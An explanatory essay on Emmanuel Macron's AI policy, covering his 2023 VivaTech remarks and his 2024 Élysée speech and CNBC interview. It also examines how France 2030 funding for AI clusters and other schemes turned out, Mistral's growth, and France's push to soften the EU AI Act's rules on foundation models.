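# Emmanuel Macron on French AI and its regulation: VivaTech 2023, May 2024 and the Paris summit

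## What Macron said, where and when

Emmanuel Macron, president of France since 2017, set out his policy on artificial intelligence (AI) on two occasions. On 14 June 2023 he answered questions on stage at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. On 21 May 2024, the day before the next VivaTech opened, he gave a speech and a television interview at the Élysée Palace, the president's official residence. People often mistakenly place these 2024 remarks at the fair. Both times he promised public money for French AI and took a position on how the European Union (EU) should regulate it.

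### The fair, the strategy and the law

The advertising group Publicis and the press group Les Echos created VivaTech, short for Viva Technology, in 2016, according to Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad. The fair runs for four days each year at the Porte de Versailles exhibition centre, three for the trade and one for the public. Attendance passed 150,000 for the first time in 2023. Start-ups come to find customers and investors, though O'Brien (2023), in *Government Gone Wild*, described a floor dominated by the post office, the Paris transport authority, the luxury group LVMH and other incumbents keen to look inventive. O'Brien also noted how many new programmes the French government announced there. Les Echos (2023), whose parent company co-owns the fair, wrote that Macron was present "as at every edition".

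In March 2018 Cédric Villani, a prize-winning mathematician and member of parliament for Macron's party, delivered a report on what France should do about AI. CNFPT's *3ème concours d'administrateur territorial* (2025), an exam paper for senior local-government posts, includes extracts from it. Macron based the first national AI strategy on the report, and said on stage in 2023 that he had committed €1.5 billion. The strategy's first phase, from 2018, focused mainly on organising research. The second began in 2022 and aimed to get AI into use across the economy, according to the French government's *France 2030* (2024).

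Most of the money for the second phase comes from France 2030, a €54 billion state investment plan that also covers health, energy, cars, aircraft and space. A secretariat under the prime minister steers the plan, and four public bodies carry it out, including Bpifrance, the state investment bank. Laboratories and companies apply through competitive calls and the state picks the winners, so the recipients may not be known for some time after Macron announces a programme. At VivaTech in 2023 he announced a programme of "AI clusters", university-led centres for research and training, as the French government's *France 2030* (2023) recorded two days later. He named the nine winners at the Élysée in May 2024.

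The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, regulates riskier uses more strictly. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. It places few or no requirements on many everyday uses. Companies that build general-purpose models, the large models used in many different products, have separate duties. In 2023 most people in the debate called these foundation models.

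EU laws like the AI Act begin with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, which published this one in April 2021. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then separately adopt positions on the text. Their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues to agree on one version, which both bodies must approve. France therefore has a vote in the Council, but its government can at most influence Parliament's version.

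Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, the day Macron spoke. The Innovator, a business publication, noted that one of its VivaTech panels on AI ethics began an hour and a half after the vote. Corbet (2023), in *France's Macron wants to boost AI*, wrote for the Associated Press that European lawmakers had "signed off" on the world's first comprehensive AI rules, but the vote only set Parliament's opening position for the trilogues. The member states had set theirs six months earlier. A political agreement followed in December 2023, and Parliament gave its final approval in March 2024. The Council gave its own on 21 May 2024, the day of the Élysée speech. Macron's government could therefore still help to change the text when he spoke in June 2023, but by the Élysée speech the text was finished and only its application remained open.

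### June 2023: four questions at VivaTech

Macron appeared on Stage One at VivaTech 2023 on Wednesday, the fair's opening day. Four entrepreneurs joined him and each asked him one question, according to The French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023). One was Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral AI, a new Paris company that was building large language models and had just announced a record first funding round. Another was Gilles Meyer, whose firm makes vests that let the wearer feel events in virtual reality. A photograph of the session also shows Laurence Grand-Clément, a technology executive, and the investor Tatiana Jama, who were presumably the other two.

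Mensch asked the first question. He said new AI methods would transform productivity at work but needed huge investment, and that Europe could not risk depending too heavily on partners for a technology this important. He asked how France and Europe planned to bring about "European champions". He accepted that regulation was necessary, but as the discussions in the European Parliament stood, he saw "a strong risk that regulation will hamper innovation", and he asked how the text could move in the right direction.

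Mensch had a direct interest in both halves of the question, since Mistral stood to gain from public support for champions and from lighter duties on model builders. He presented money and rules as parts of a single problem, although a government can subsidise AI companies and regulate them strictly, or do neither. Macron responded on Mensch's terms.

His reply lasted 16 minutes. He began with the Villani report and the 2018 strategy, then ranked France against its competitors. He said France was well placed in continental Europe and a little behind Britain, which had produced "some great champions", while the United States and China were moving much faster than any European country. His priority was to do things "at the same time", meaning to invest and regulate together. Vanham (2023), who was in the audience for Fortune, heard him put it more bluntly in a widely repeated line, "We're going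 to invest like crazy." AFP's *Macron demands French AI 'champions'* (2023) adds that he promised €500 million, wanted more AI training and several centres of excellence, and praised projects aimed at French speakers, at a time when many people worried that English was taking over the field. He also warned against Europe writing rules before it invested.

The session also covered subjects other than AI. According to Actronika's *Vivatech 2023* (2023), Meyer asked about industrialisation, culture and the metaverse, and Macron replied by talking about a France 2030 budget for immersive culture.

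### May 2024: a speech and an interview at the Élysée

Macron hosted the second occasion, a larger one, on 21 May 2024. The cabinet met that morning. Macron joined an international AI summit in Seoul by video link from the palace, and he had round tables planned with figures such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, according to a footage listing from TEGNA (2024), an American broadcaster. The main event was at six in the evening, and the French Ministry of Culture listed it in its minister's diary as a gathering of France's greatest AI talents.

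Macron told an audience that included company founders, politicians and EU commissioners that "the city of lights will become the city of artificial intelligence", Davies (2024) reported in *Macron announces new investments in tech*, for Euronews. He called the contest over AI an "existential battle" for France and Europe, said their ability to create wealth would depend on it, and divided the work into five areas: talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance. He set a target of training 40,000 to 100,000 people a year, asked for more women in the field, and gave an advisory council the job of running public debates and "cafés" about AI around the country. He said several times that the project was European as well as French and would start with a Franco-German initiative, but did not elaborate.

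Andrew Ross Sorkin, an anchor at the American business channel CNBC, interviewed Macron the same day. The conversation lasted about half an hour and also covered wealth taxes, the European Central Bank, Gaza and TikTok. Macron summed up his AI programme as "accelerate, innovate and invest", combined with regulation "at the appropriate scale, meaning the global one".

Macron's fullest argument was about jobs, a subject the 2023 coverage hardly touches. When Sorkin suggested that higher productivity might mean fewer jobs, Macron conceded that many people would need retraining. But he said that people had also feared in the 1990s that robots would replace workers, and that high-wage economies that adopted robots anyway kept their factories, while France held back and "destroyed much more industrial capacity". On this view, the danger to jobs comes from adopting late. He offered no figures, and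 France lost factories for other reasons too. Factory robots are also an imprecise comparison for a technology that he had said minutes earlier would transform education and democracy. Still, the analogy helps explain why he treated speed as a protection for workers as well as companies.

Macron answered differently on copyright. Sorkin raised OpenAI's decision that week to withdraw a synthetic voice that resembled the actress Scarlett Johansson's. Macron said that artists and writers needed protection, and that this would require global regulation involving the United States and China. He expected to raise the issue at the AI summit due in Paris the following February.

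### Whether he appeared at the 2024 fair

Macron very probably did not appear at VivaTech 2024, which ran from 22 to 25 May, either in person or by video. On 21 May the government's spokeswoman announced that he would leave that night for New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific where riots had broken out (Associated Press, *French President Emmanuel Macron is to visit violence-hit New Caledonia*, 2024). He was there on 23 May, when he promised not to force through the voting reform behind the unrest (Rush and Leicester, *French President Macron says he won't push through voting reforms*, 2024), so he could not have visited the fair on its first two days.

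Marina Ferrari, the junior minister for digital affairs, spoke for the government at the opening ceremony. In the recording, VivaTech's *Opening & Welcome*, she refers to what the president had announced "just yesterday". In its closing release, VivaTech (2024) thanked politicians who had taken part, including Japan's prime minister and France's economy minister, but did not mention Macron. The list was not exhaustive, but the organisers are unlikely to have left out the president if he had taken part, even by video.

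It is less certain that the organisers ever billed him as a speaker. *Vivatech 2024* (2024), an events page from GENCI, the French public supercomputing body, lists him as one. Yet its exhibitor and start-up numbers match those that ONE's *Vivatech 2024* (2024) gives for 2023, so the line about Macron may also be left over from the previous year. He is missing from the long speaker list in VivaTech's (2024) press kit for the fair and from the names in Davies's (2024) Euronews preview, *AI, climate, deep tech... and Elon Musk*. These omissions don't quite settle the question, because presidents confirm late. VivaTech (2025) announced his session at the following year's fair only the day before it opened.

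The confusion over the place is understandable. In its press release, the government described the Élysée gathering as held "en marge" (on the sidelines) of VivaTech, and much of the audience was in Paris for the fair. Macron told Sorkin that "here, we have VivaTech", meaning Paris that week.

### Recordings and transcripts

Neither occasion has an official word-for-word transcript that is easy to find. Actronika links to a video of the whole 2023 session. The French Tech Journal published an English translation of the 16-minute answer, but only paying subscribers can read past the opening lines. Campus France's *France bets on artificial intelligence* links to an Élysée page on the president's VivaTech announcements. Judging by its title, the page is a list of measures. Most of what circulates from the session is therefore a handful of sentences that news agencies selected and translated.

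The record of the 2024 speech is similar and consists of press reports, the government's release and a post Macron wrote the next day. Brussels Signal's *Macron pledges to make France the leader in AI* (2024) reproduces the post, in which he says the speech took place "hier" (yesterday).

The interview is much better documented. Macron spoke in English, so his words needed no translation, and CNBC (2024) released long excerpts from an unofficial transcript when it aired the interview on 23 May. The excerpts omit several of Sorkin's questions. One answer opens with "I think it's wrong", and only CNBC's news report, carried by NBC Los Angeles, makes clear that Macron meant the view in Washington that Brussels uses regulation to hold back American technology companies.

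A second transcript, which software produced from CNBC's video *French President Emmanuel Macron on AI, geopolitics and the economy*, also circulates online. It breaks off early and is too inaccurate to quote safely. Where Macron spoke of being able to regulate "in appropriate terms", it has "inappropriate terms", and it has "the Lisei" for the Élysée and "the world's tax" for the wealth tax. Both transcripts date the Paris summit to "February 2015", so Macron probably misspoke; he meant 2025.

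CNBC's report has errors too. It quotes Macron as saying that Europe is "less productive" to its economies than the United States, but the channel's transcript has "less protective", which fits his complaint about European naivety towards China. It also cuts off his sentence about regulating at "the appropriate scale" after that phrase, leaving out which scale he meant.

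## Public money and French champions

Macron usually used "champion" to mean a home-grown company able to compete with the largest American and Chinese ones, but in a post before his 2023 appearance at VivaTech he wanted France itself "to be the champion", in The Innovator's translation. In the CNBC interview at the Élysée in May 2024, he spoke instead of "big players". He told Sorkin that Europe needed many more of them and that Mistral could be one. He called it "insane" that "the big giants just come from China and the U.S.", NBC Los Angeles reported.

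The word "champion" conflates French ownership, technical rank and independence from American firms, though a company can have any one of these without the others. DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI laboratory, is among the strongest in the world but belongs to Google. The French government also conflated them in its press release after the Élysée speech, claiming that the most powerful models of the day had come from France and citing Mistral Large and two versions of Meta's Llama. It also counted Google's and Meta's French research centres as a national success. There is a case for that, since Mistral's three founders had worked at DeepMind and Meta, but hosting American laboratories does not make a country less dependent on American companies.

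### The 2023 package

The €500 million in new funding that Macron promised at VivaTech was for universities, although AFP reported that it was meant to "create champions". Two days later, the French government's press release *France 2030 : Emmanuel Macron annonce un effort sans précédent de la France* (2023) reserved the money for five to ten AI clusters. The government wanted to place at least three French institutions in the world's top 50 for AI and double the number of highly trained specialists.

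The state also put smaller sums into other projects, including €40 million for "digital commons", meaning training data and trained models open to anyone, and €25 million for AI Booster, which helps smaller firms adopt AI. It planned to enlarge Jean Zay, a public supercomputer outside Paris, and to have a far bigger machine in 2025. Macron also announced an international challenge on general-purpose AI, in which leading teams from around the world would spend months on increasingly hard tasks. Separately, Bpifrance (2023) set aside €50 million to buy early stakes in generative AI start-ups. The amounts specified total €615 million, of which about four-fifths was for universities and only Bpifrance's €50 million was reserved for start-ups.

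Campus France lists two more sums from the same visit: €7 billion for technology companies, to come from institutional investors, and €200 million for immersive culture and the metaverse.

The Innovator described the €500 million as additional to €1.5 billion pledged earlier. But *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's state auditor, dates the cluster scheme to November 2021, when the government launched the second phase of its AI strategy and promised €1.5 billion of state money for that phase. At VivaTech, Macron was largely re-announcing the biggest item in an existing plan, this time with a call for applications. The commons and the Jean Zay upgrade were new. The 2021 plan predated ChatGPT, so officials had to cut other schemes to fund generative AI. Budget pressure led to further cuts, and the state ended up programming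 €1.055 billion for the phase, about 30% less than it had promised.

The auditors' figures show what happened to the four main schemes:

| Scheme | Announced in June 2023 | Final budget | Paid by 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI clusters | €500 million | €360 million | €61 million |
| Digital commons | €40 million | €58 million | €9 million |
| Jean Zay upgrade | no figure | €40 million | €40 million |
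| AI Booster | €25 million | €10 million | €7.5 million |

The Jean Zay supercomputer is the clearest success. Its capacity more than tripled, from 37 to 126 quadrillion operations a second, and researchers now ask for over five times the computing time it has. The bigger machine is late. In November 2025 the auditors expected it to be finished by the end of 2026.

AI Booster did worst. The state cut its budget in the year Macron announced the programme, because officials thought that investing in French AI "champions" would spread the technology faster than advising firms one by one. About 700 companies paid for a first diagnosis, and 120 went on to a detailed plan. Together, that roughly matches the 800 services Bpifrance had forecast, but the government had spoken of reaching several thousand companies, which is plausible only if one counts webinars. Bpifrance lacked the money for a final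 step in which firms would have tried out the chosen tool, so it dropped that step.

The state had paid out €289 million over the whole phase by mid-2025. The auditors attribute the delays partly to careful selection, partly to France 2030's complicated procedures, and partly to the habit of waiting for political confirmation at annual events such as VivaTech.

### How €500 million became €360 million

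The agency ANR, which ran the cluster competition, reports in *IA Cluster* that it opened the call on 15 June 2023, the day after Macron's VivaTech session. Twelve groups submitted full bids to an international jury chaired by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Antoine Bordes of the defence company Helsing. The jury turned down three. With the evaluation nearly over, the state cut the budget from €500 million to €360 million, shortened the projects from seven years to five, and asked the remaining bidders to revise their plans.

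The annual rate hardly changed: €500 million over seven years is €71 million a year, and €360 million over five is €72 million. What the universities lost was the last two years. (The auditors put the starting budget at €450 million, which makes the cut 20% instead of 28%.)

The government's release of May 2024 lists the nine grants under the coordinating universities:

| University | Cluster | Grant |
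|---|---|---|
| Paris Sciences et Lettres | PR[AI]RIE-PSAI | €75 million |
| Grenoble Alpes | MIAI | €70 million |
| Institut Polytechnique de Paris | Hi! PARIS | €70 million |
| Sorbonne | PostGenAI@Paris | €35 million |
| Lorraine | ENACT | €30 million |
| Paris-Saclay | DATAIA | €20 million |
| Toulouse | ANITI | €20 million |
| Côte d'Azur | 3IA Côte d'Azur | €20 million |
| Rennes | SequoIA | €20 million |
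| **Total** | | **€360 million** |

Davies and Brussels Signal both reported €400 million. The €40 million difference from the €360 million figure is probably a research-chair scheme, first announced that month, for universities willing to create permanent posts. The government had committed none of that money by mid-2025 and has since moved the scheme to the strategy's third phase. The figures of €500 million, €400 million and €360 million therefore describe essentially one programme, and adding the 2023 and 2024 announcements together counts it twice.

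Macron said recruitment at the centres "has to happen very quickly", according to Research Professional News. The prime minister did not sign the funding decision until November 2024.

Of the nine winners, four had been state-backed AI institutes since 2019 and three others had organised themselves in the meantime, so only Lorraine and Rennes were newcomers. The auditors generally like the scheme and note that companies put in far more than the required 20%. Their main objection is that the grants mostly pay for temporary contracts, so universities cannot use them to hire the permanent teachers that lasting courses need. The corporate partners include Meta, at two of the Paris clusters, and China's Huawei, at Grenoble, so the clusters evidently did not have to be independent of foreign technology companies.

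### The other promises of May 2024

Macron's target is to raise the number of people trained in AI each year from 40,000 to 100,000. According to the auditors, the cluster universities trained 39,200 in 2023 and aim for 101,600 in 2030. Bachelor's degrees account for the largest part of the increase, rising from 9,000 to 34,000, while doctorates rise only from 2,200 to 3,600. Most of the extra graduates will probably apply AI in other jobs rather than build new models for a company like Mistral.

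Macron also announced an investment fund of a "significant" size, with a quarter of the money coming from the state. Davies reported no amount. No later record of a fund on those terms is easy to find, and the auditors' tables do not list one. However, those tables cover only the AI strategy's own budget, and the state could have paid for the fund from another.

The international challenge seems to have disappeared. In June 2023 the government promised rules for it within a few weeks, but eleven months later it still listed the challenge among schemes it had yet to set up. The auditors' tables don't include the challenge, so it probably never received a budget.

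Macron gave the advisory council €10 million for its public debates. It is unclear how much the council spent, but the auditors concluded that reaching the general public had not been a priority of the strategy.

The government put France 2030's total for AI at nearly €2.5 billion that week, more than twice the auditors' €1.055 billion. The figures differ largely because the auditors counted only the AI strategy. If AI work under other France 2030 programmes is included, the state had committed €3.4 billion by the end of 2024.

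### Mistral and H

Mistral announced its €105 million first funding round in the week of VivaTech 2023, so Macron's package cannot have caused it. The company was four weeks old, with few employees and no products (Vanham and Gordon, 2023, *France President Emmanuel Macron isn’t worried about A.I. destroying humanity*), so investors were betting on three researchers.

Its ownership was mixed from the start. O'Brien reported that Lightspeed, an American venture capital firm, led the round. The other investors included Eric Schmidt, the French billionaires Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé, several European funds and Bpifrance. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was among the founding shareholders.

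The state contributed through that Bpifrance stake and through persuasion. The auditors credit the government's AI coordinator with meeting the main founders in the field, often before they had set up a company or decided to set it up in France. These meetings are better evidence that policy helped than the 2023 announcements, since the state committed none of the money for digital commons until June 2024.

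In February 2024 Mistral agreed to offer its newest models to customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft invested €15 million. That would buy less than 2% of Mistral, which was then worth over $1 billion. Access to Azure's customers mattered more than the money, and it made Mistral partly dependent on a competitor to sell its models.

Sorkin asked Macron how he would feel about Microsoft buying Mistral outright. "I would prefer them to become independent and grow on their own," he replied, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Says He’d Prefer That Mistral AI Grow ‘on Their Own’* (2024). He attached no policy to this preference. Earlier that month he had celebrated Microsoft's plan to spend €4 billion on data centres and AI in France. He evidently wanted French companies to stay independent but was content for American ones to supply much of the computing.

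In the same interview he praised H, a French start-up that had just announced a first funding round of $220 million. H had barely launched and, like Mistral a year before, had little to show yet beyond its founders and its funding.

Macron still holds up Mistral as France's champion. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) put its valuation at over €21 billion in October 2026. That month the company presented Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It uses only 49 billion of them at each step, which reduces the computing it needs. Mistral has since published the parameters for others to download, as The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

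The evidence is less favorable on technical rank. In Mistral's own preliminary tests, Large 4 was competitive with open Chinese models on several tasks but fell short of the best American systems. An independent ranking would be unlikely to place it higher, since companies seldom publish tests that undersell their products. The auditors judge that France leads Europe, including Britain, in generative AI, but they expressly exclude the United States and China from the comparison, whereas Macron's definition of a champion includes them.

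Mistral now also runs computing centres in Europe and sells software to companies alongside its models, which should reduce its reliance on American cloud services. In November 2026 Macron presented it as Europe's best asset in AI and gave figures of €50 billion over five years and a gigawatt of computing before 2028, according to Qué!'s *Macron señala a Mistral IA como la baza europea* (2026). By comparison, the whole of France 2030 comes to €54 billion across all industries. Private investors would presumably have to supply most of the money, and the more of them are American, the harder it will be to keep the company both large and French.

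### How critics and defenders judge the record

People at the Élysée gathering in 2024 worried about American money. *VivaTech 2024* (Davies, 2024) reported that Schmidt, an American investor in Mistral, complained that most European firms "sell out too early". Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, said that billions of euros left Europe each year for investment in the United States. In DW's *France is reaching for the stars in artificial intelligence* (2024), Noah Greene of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that investors prefer America because they know the talent and infrastructure are already there. He also blamed France's complex labour law. Véronique Ventos, who co-founded the Paris start-up NukkAI, replied that labour law had never held her company back and that French researchers and support programmes were good reasons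 to stay.

The economist Philippe Aghion, who co-wrote a report for the government in March 2024, thought the state was spending far too little. He told DW that AI could add 0.8% a year to French output for a decade if the state invested at least €25 billion. Brussels Signal gives the report's figure as €5 billion a year for five years. The second phase of the strategy came to about €350 million a year, roughly a fourteenth of that.

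By June 2026, when Macron made his last VivaTech appearance as president, start-up founders and their lobbyists could judge nearly ten years of his policy. Venture investment in French start-ups had risen from €2.1 billion in 2016 to €7.3 billion in 2025, according to figures from the accounting firm EY in Maddyness' *VivaTech* (2026). Maya Noël, who runs the start-up lobby France Digitale, called the overall record positive. But she added that French companies were "growing much more slowly than our non-European competitors", which is the comparison that matters for a policy of building champions. Her criticism has some support in research spending, which has stayed at about 2.2% of French GDP since 2010, compared with 3.4% in the United States.

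The number of French AI start-ups has grown faster than their funding. The auditors count over 1,000 in 2025, twice as many as in 2021, and say they raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. The government earlier claimed €3.2 billion for 2022. The two funding totals may use different definitions of an AI company, but together they are little evidence of an investment boom.

Olivier Perroquin, head of the cybersecurity start-up AnozrWay, stressed the importance of Bpifrance but noted that it was older than Macron's presidency. He also criticised weak public purchasing, and the auditors agree with him on this. They found that the state had made very little use of its buying power and that its digital department preferred to build AI tools in-house, sometimes with poor results. A large public contract gives a young company revenue and a customer it can cite when selling to others, without the state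 having to take a stake.

Defenders of the policy answer that it has kept skilled people in France. Marina Ferrari, the digital minister in 2024, told Davies that researchers were returning from abroad and that others were no longer leaving. Anne Le Hénanff, who now holds the post, describes herself as "Mistral's sales representative". The state has also begun to buy more. In June 2025 the higher education ministry and the universities' shared IT agency started work with a large French AI company on an assistant for students and staff, and the government invited suppliers to show what their products could do for public services.

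## The argument that Europe was regulating too early and too rigidly

At VivaTech in June 2023, Mensch also asked about the AI Act, which he feared would hamper innovation. Macron broadly shared that fear. That autumn, his government tried to keep binding rules for foundation models out of the law. It failed, though the final rules were lighter than Parliament had wanted.

### What Macron argued at VivaTech

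Macron said that Europe was "too far behind in terms of innovation" and "regulating too slowly", according to AP (2023). He called the EU talks a "good debate" but expected the finished rules to rest on "presuppositions and knowledge that are almost already obsolete". He was also "very cautious" about making them "too rigid".

Macron had a point when he complained that the law was out of date. The Commission wrote its proposal in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and organised it around particular uses such as recruitment. A model that can both draft contracts and give medical advice does not fit neatly into a list of uses. Parliament had noticed the same gap and filled it by adding duties for foundation models. French model builders came to dislike these duties more than any other part of the text, and Macron resisted them even though they were the main attempt to update the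 law.

The law firm Kramer Levin quotes Macron as wanting to take part in regulation "with the broadest possible scope", because "the tighter the scope, the more rigidity we create for innovation". He probably meant geographical scope, since a law that covers more activities normally restricts companies more. AP reports that he wanted wider talks including Britain and the United States, and that he suggested involving UNESCO and the OECD, two international organisations based in Paris. On this reading, he was arguing that rules become a handicap when Europe imposes them alone.

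That is only partly true of the AI Act, which applies to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, so OpenAI has the same duties in France as Mistral. European start-ups are still worse off in one respect, because they usually depend on their home market at first, while American ones can grow at home before they have to follow EU rules.

Macron said the worst case would be for Europe to invest much less than the United States and China, fail to create champions, and "decide to start with regulation". His objection was to regulating first, which doesn't imply that the AI Act was a bad law. Europe could have avoided his worst case by investing more, even with the Act unchanged.

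The complaint that Europe was "regulating too slowly" can be reconciled with this warning if the problem was the EU's pace. A law that takes five years to write and apply will describe old technology, so legislators should keep it short and revise it often. Macron's preference for international rules is much harder to reconcile with a wish for speed. The EU needed three years to get 27 governments to agree, and a wider negotiation would almost certainly have taken longer. Negotiating through the OECD would also have left out China, which is not a member.

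### From VivaTech to Toulouse

Mensch's question probably did not surprise Macron. Days before the fair, Bloomberg (2023) reported on a meeting at the Élysée where guests including Mensch and Charles Gorintin, a co-founder of the insurance start-up Alan, discussed the AI Act. Gorintin was also one of Mistral's original shareholders, according to company filings that O'Brien described. At the end of June another shareholder, the former digital minister Cédric O, helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that Parliament's text would damage competitiveness.

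By late October the trilogue negotiators were moving towards a tiered system, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules for any foundation models, and Parliament's officials walked out of a technical meeting in November. Germany had its own model developer to consider, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg.

Macron took the same position in public on 17 November. AFP's *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes him as saying that regulation should be "controlled, not punitive" and should "regulate the uses" of AI instead of the technology. In June he had objected mainly to the timing and reach of the rules, but he now also objected to what they regulated, much as Mistral did.

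A joint paper by the three governments, which became public the next day, proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, documents that describe what a model can do, how it was tested and where it falls short. The word "mandatory" meant little, because companies would have helped to write the code and would have faced no penalties at first. The governments left room for penalties if developers repeatedly broke it.

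Parliament's negotiators refused to leave foundation models to self-regulation, and the deal the two sides reached on 8 December included binding duties. Macron criticised the deal three days later in Toulouse. He said Europe could choose to regulate faster and more strictly than its main competitors, but then "we will regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent". He pointed out that Britain would have no such rules for foundation models, and he wanted the EU to review the law regularly and change it if it drove innovators away.

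In six months, Macron had gone from complaining that Europe regulated too slowly to complaining that it regulated too fast. His comparison with competitors was also questionable, because China and the United States had introduced rules of their own. China had applied binding rules to public generative AI services since August 2023, and that October President Biden had ordered developers of the largest American models to report their safety tests to the government. The EU's law was broader than either.

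France spent the next few weeks looking for ways to soften the text. Germany and Italy dropped their resistance, and on 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed it. Macron again called for global rules in his CNBC interview at the Élysée in May, but did not suggest how to get them. In Berlin that October he returned to the broader complaint that Europe was "overregulating and under-investing".

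### Whether to regulate models or their uses

Mensch made the fullest case for the French position in a public statement in November 2023. He argued that the AI Act had begun as a product-safety law and should remain one. He compared a foundation model to a programming language, which programmers can use to write a hospital's diagnostic software or a computer virus, and said that governments regulate the software rather than the language. If the makers of a diagnostic tool had to prove that it was safe, he argued, they would look for models that made this easy, and developers like Mistral would compete to supply such models.

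He also objected to the tiers because large companies could afford the lawyers that the upper tier would require and newcomers could not. He thought the rules would therefore protect the companies already in the lead, none of them European. But he also thought voluntary commitments were worth little and wanted binding law for products, so he partly disagreed with the governments' paper. If legislators insisted on tiers, he preferred a clear test to the vague term "highly capable". He said the best test would be to evaluate the finished model, and the second best would be to measure the computing used to train it.

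The comparison with programming languages is flawed because a language does nothing until somebody writes a program in it, whereas a trained model already has abilities, sometimes ones its developer did not intend. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a user only has to ask. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, was among the researchers who argued that such risks lie in the model itself and that governments should not leave them to codes of conduct. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can add filters, but it usually cannot inspect the training data or remove the ability. A flaw in one model may also affect thousands of products built on it.

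Critics also objected that if the law put every duty on applications, the companies that build on models would have to pay to show that those models were safe, often without the information to do so. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, therefore asked for a fairer division of responsibility. Europe has far more companies that use foundation models than companies that make them, and most of the leading models are American. An exemption meant to help Mistral would have helped OpenAI and Google too, partly at the expense of their European customers.

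Mensch answered that customers would push developers to make safer models. A bank that can choose among suppliers can do this, but a five-person start-up can't make Google hand over its test results. He argued more convincingly that no developer can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. That is a good reason to regulate uses as well as models, but it doesn't show that developers should have no duties for what only they can test.

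Thierry Breton, the French commissioner in charge of the law, had to defend it against his own country's government. When technology executives threatened to leave Europe over it, he replied that none would, "as the EU market is the biggest digital market", Kramer Levin reports. This was a good answer to American companies, although Meta and Apple later held back some AI features from Europe, mainly over privacy and competition rules. It did not address the concern of Mensch, who had no plans to leave but worried about growing more slowly than his rivals. Breton replied to Mistral more bluntly in a newspaper interview that November, saying the company was defending its business and not the public interest.

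Critics felt vindicated in February 2024, when Mistral announced its partnership with Microsoft. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the law in Parliament, said talk of European champions had been a front for big American companies and regulators had been tricked. The deal doesn't prove this, since a small company may sincerely want independence and still need a distributor. But it weakened the argument that lighter rules for Mistral would make Europe less dependent on American firms.

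### What France got in the final text

The Act that emerged lies between Parliament's position and the joint paper, and closer to Parliament's on the question of principle.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Assess and reduce risks, test, document and register | Model cards and codes of conduct | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data |
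| Most powerful models | No separate tier | No separate tier | Also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines |

France lost the argument over whether to have binding rules, but it did better at limiting how many companies would face the demanding ones. Parliament had wanted every developer to assess and reduce risks. Under the final text, only developers of models with "systemic risk" must do so, meaning models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, as the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out. Mistral's models were below that figure when the negotiators agreed on it, and probably only OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were above it.

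The exemption for open models helped Mistral too. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer that publishes its model under a free licence, including the parameters, need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. A separate exemption covers AI systems released under open licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025). Neither exemption covers models that Mistral sells without publishing.

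The exemption from documentation also excludes models with systemic risk, and Mistral's models have been approaching the threshold for that category. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations for each active parameter and each token, or word fragment, of training text. Mistral's Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters at a time, so it would pass the threshold at roughly 34 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large model today. Mistral may therefore now be subject to a rule that did not affect it in 2023, because it has grown as Macron hoped.

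Macron's worry about obsolete knowledge also applies to the threshold. The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to its ability, and it gets rougher as developers learn to train equally capable models with less. The drafters expected this. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the law "initially" sets the threshold at 10^25 and that the models it covers "may change over time". The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law, and it can also classify a model below it as a systemic risk because of the model's abilities or reach. This is close to the adaptable regulation Macron called for in June, and it is in the chapter his government fought hardest.

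The codes of conduct remained, but their role changed. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their legal duties, which apply whether or not they follow the code. Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Most of the leading American developers therefore accepted a European rule without waiting for it to become global.

### Enforcement and delay

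The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

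The EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff when enforcement of the AI Act began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent experts supports its work, and employees of AI companies can report violations through a secure channel (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Macron worried that the rules would be too rigid, but with so few staff, weak enforcement is at least as likely to be a problem.

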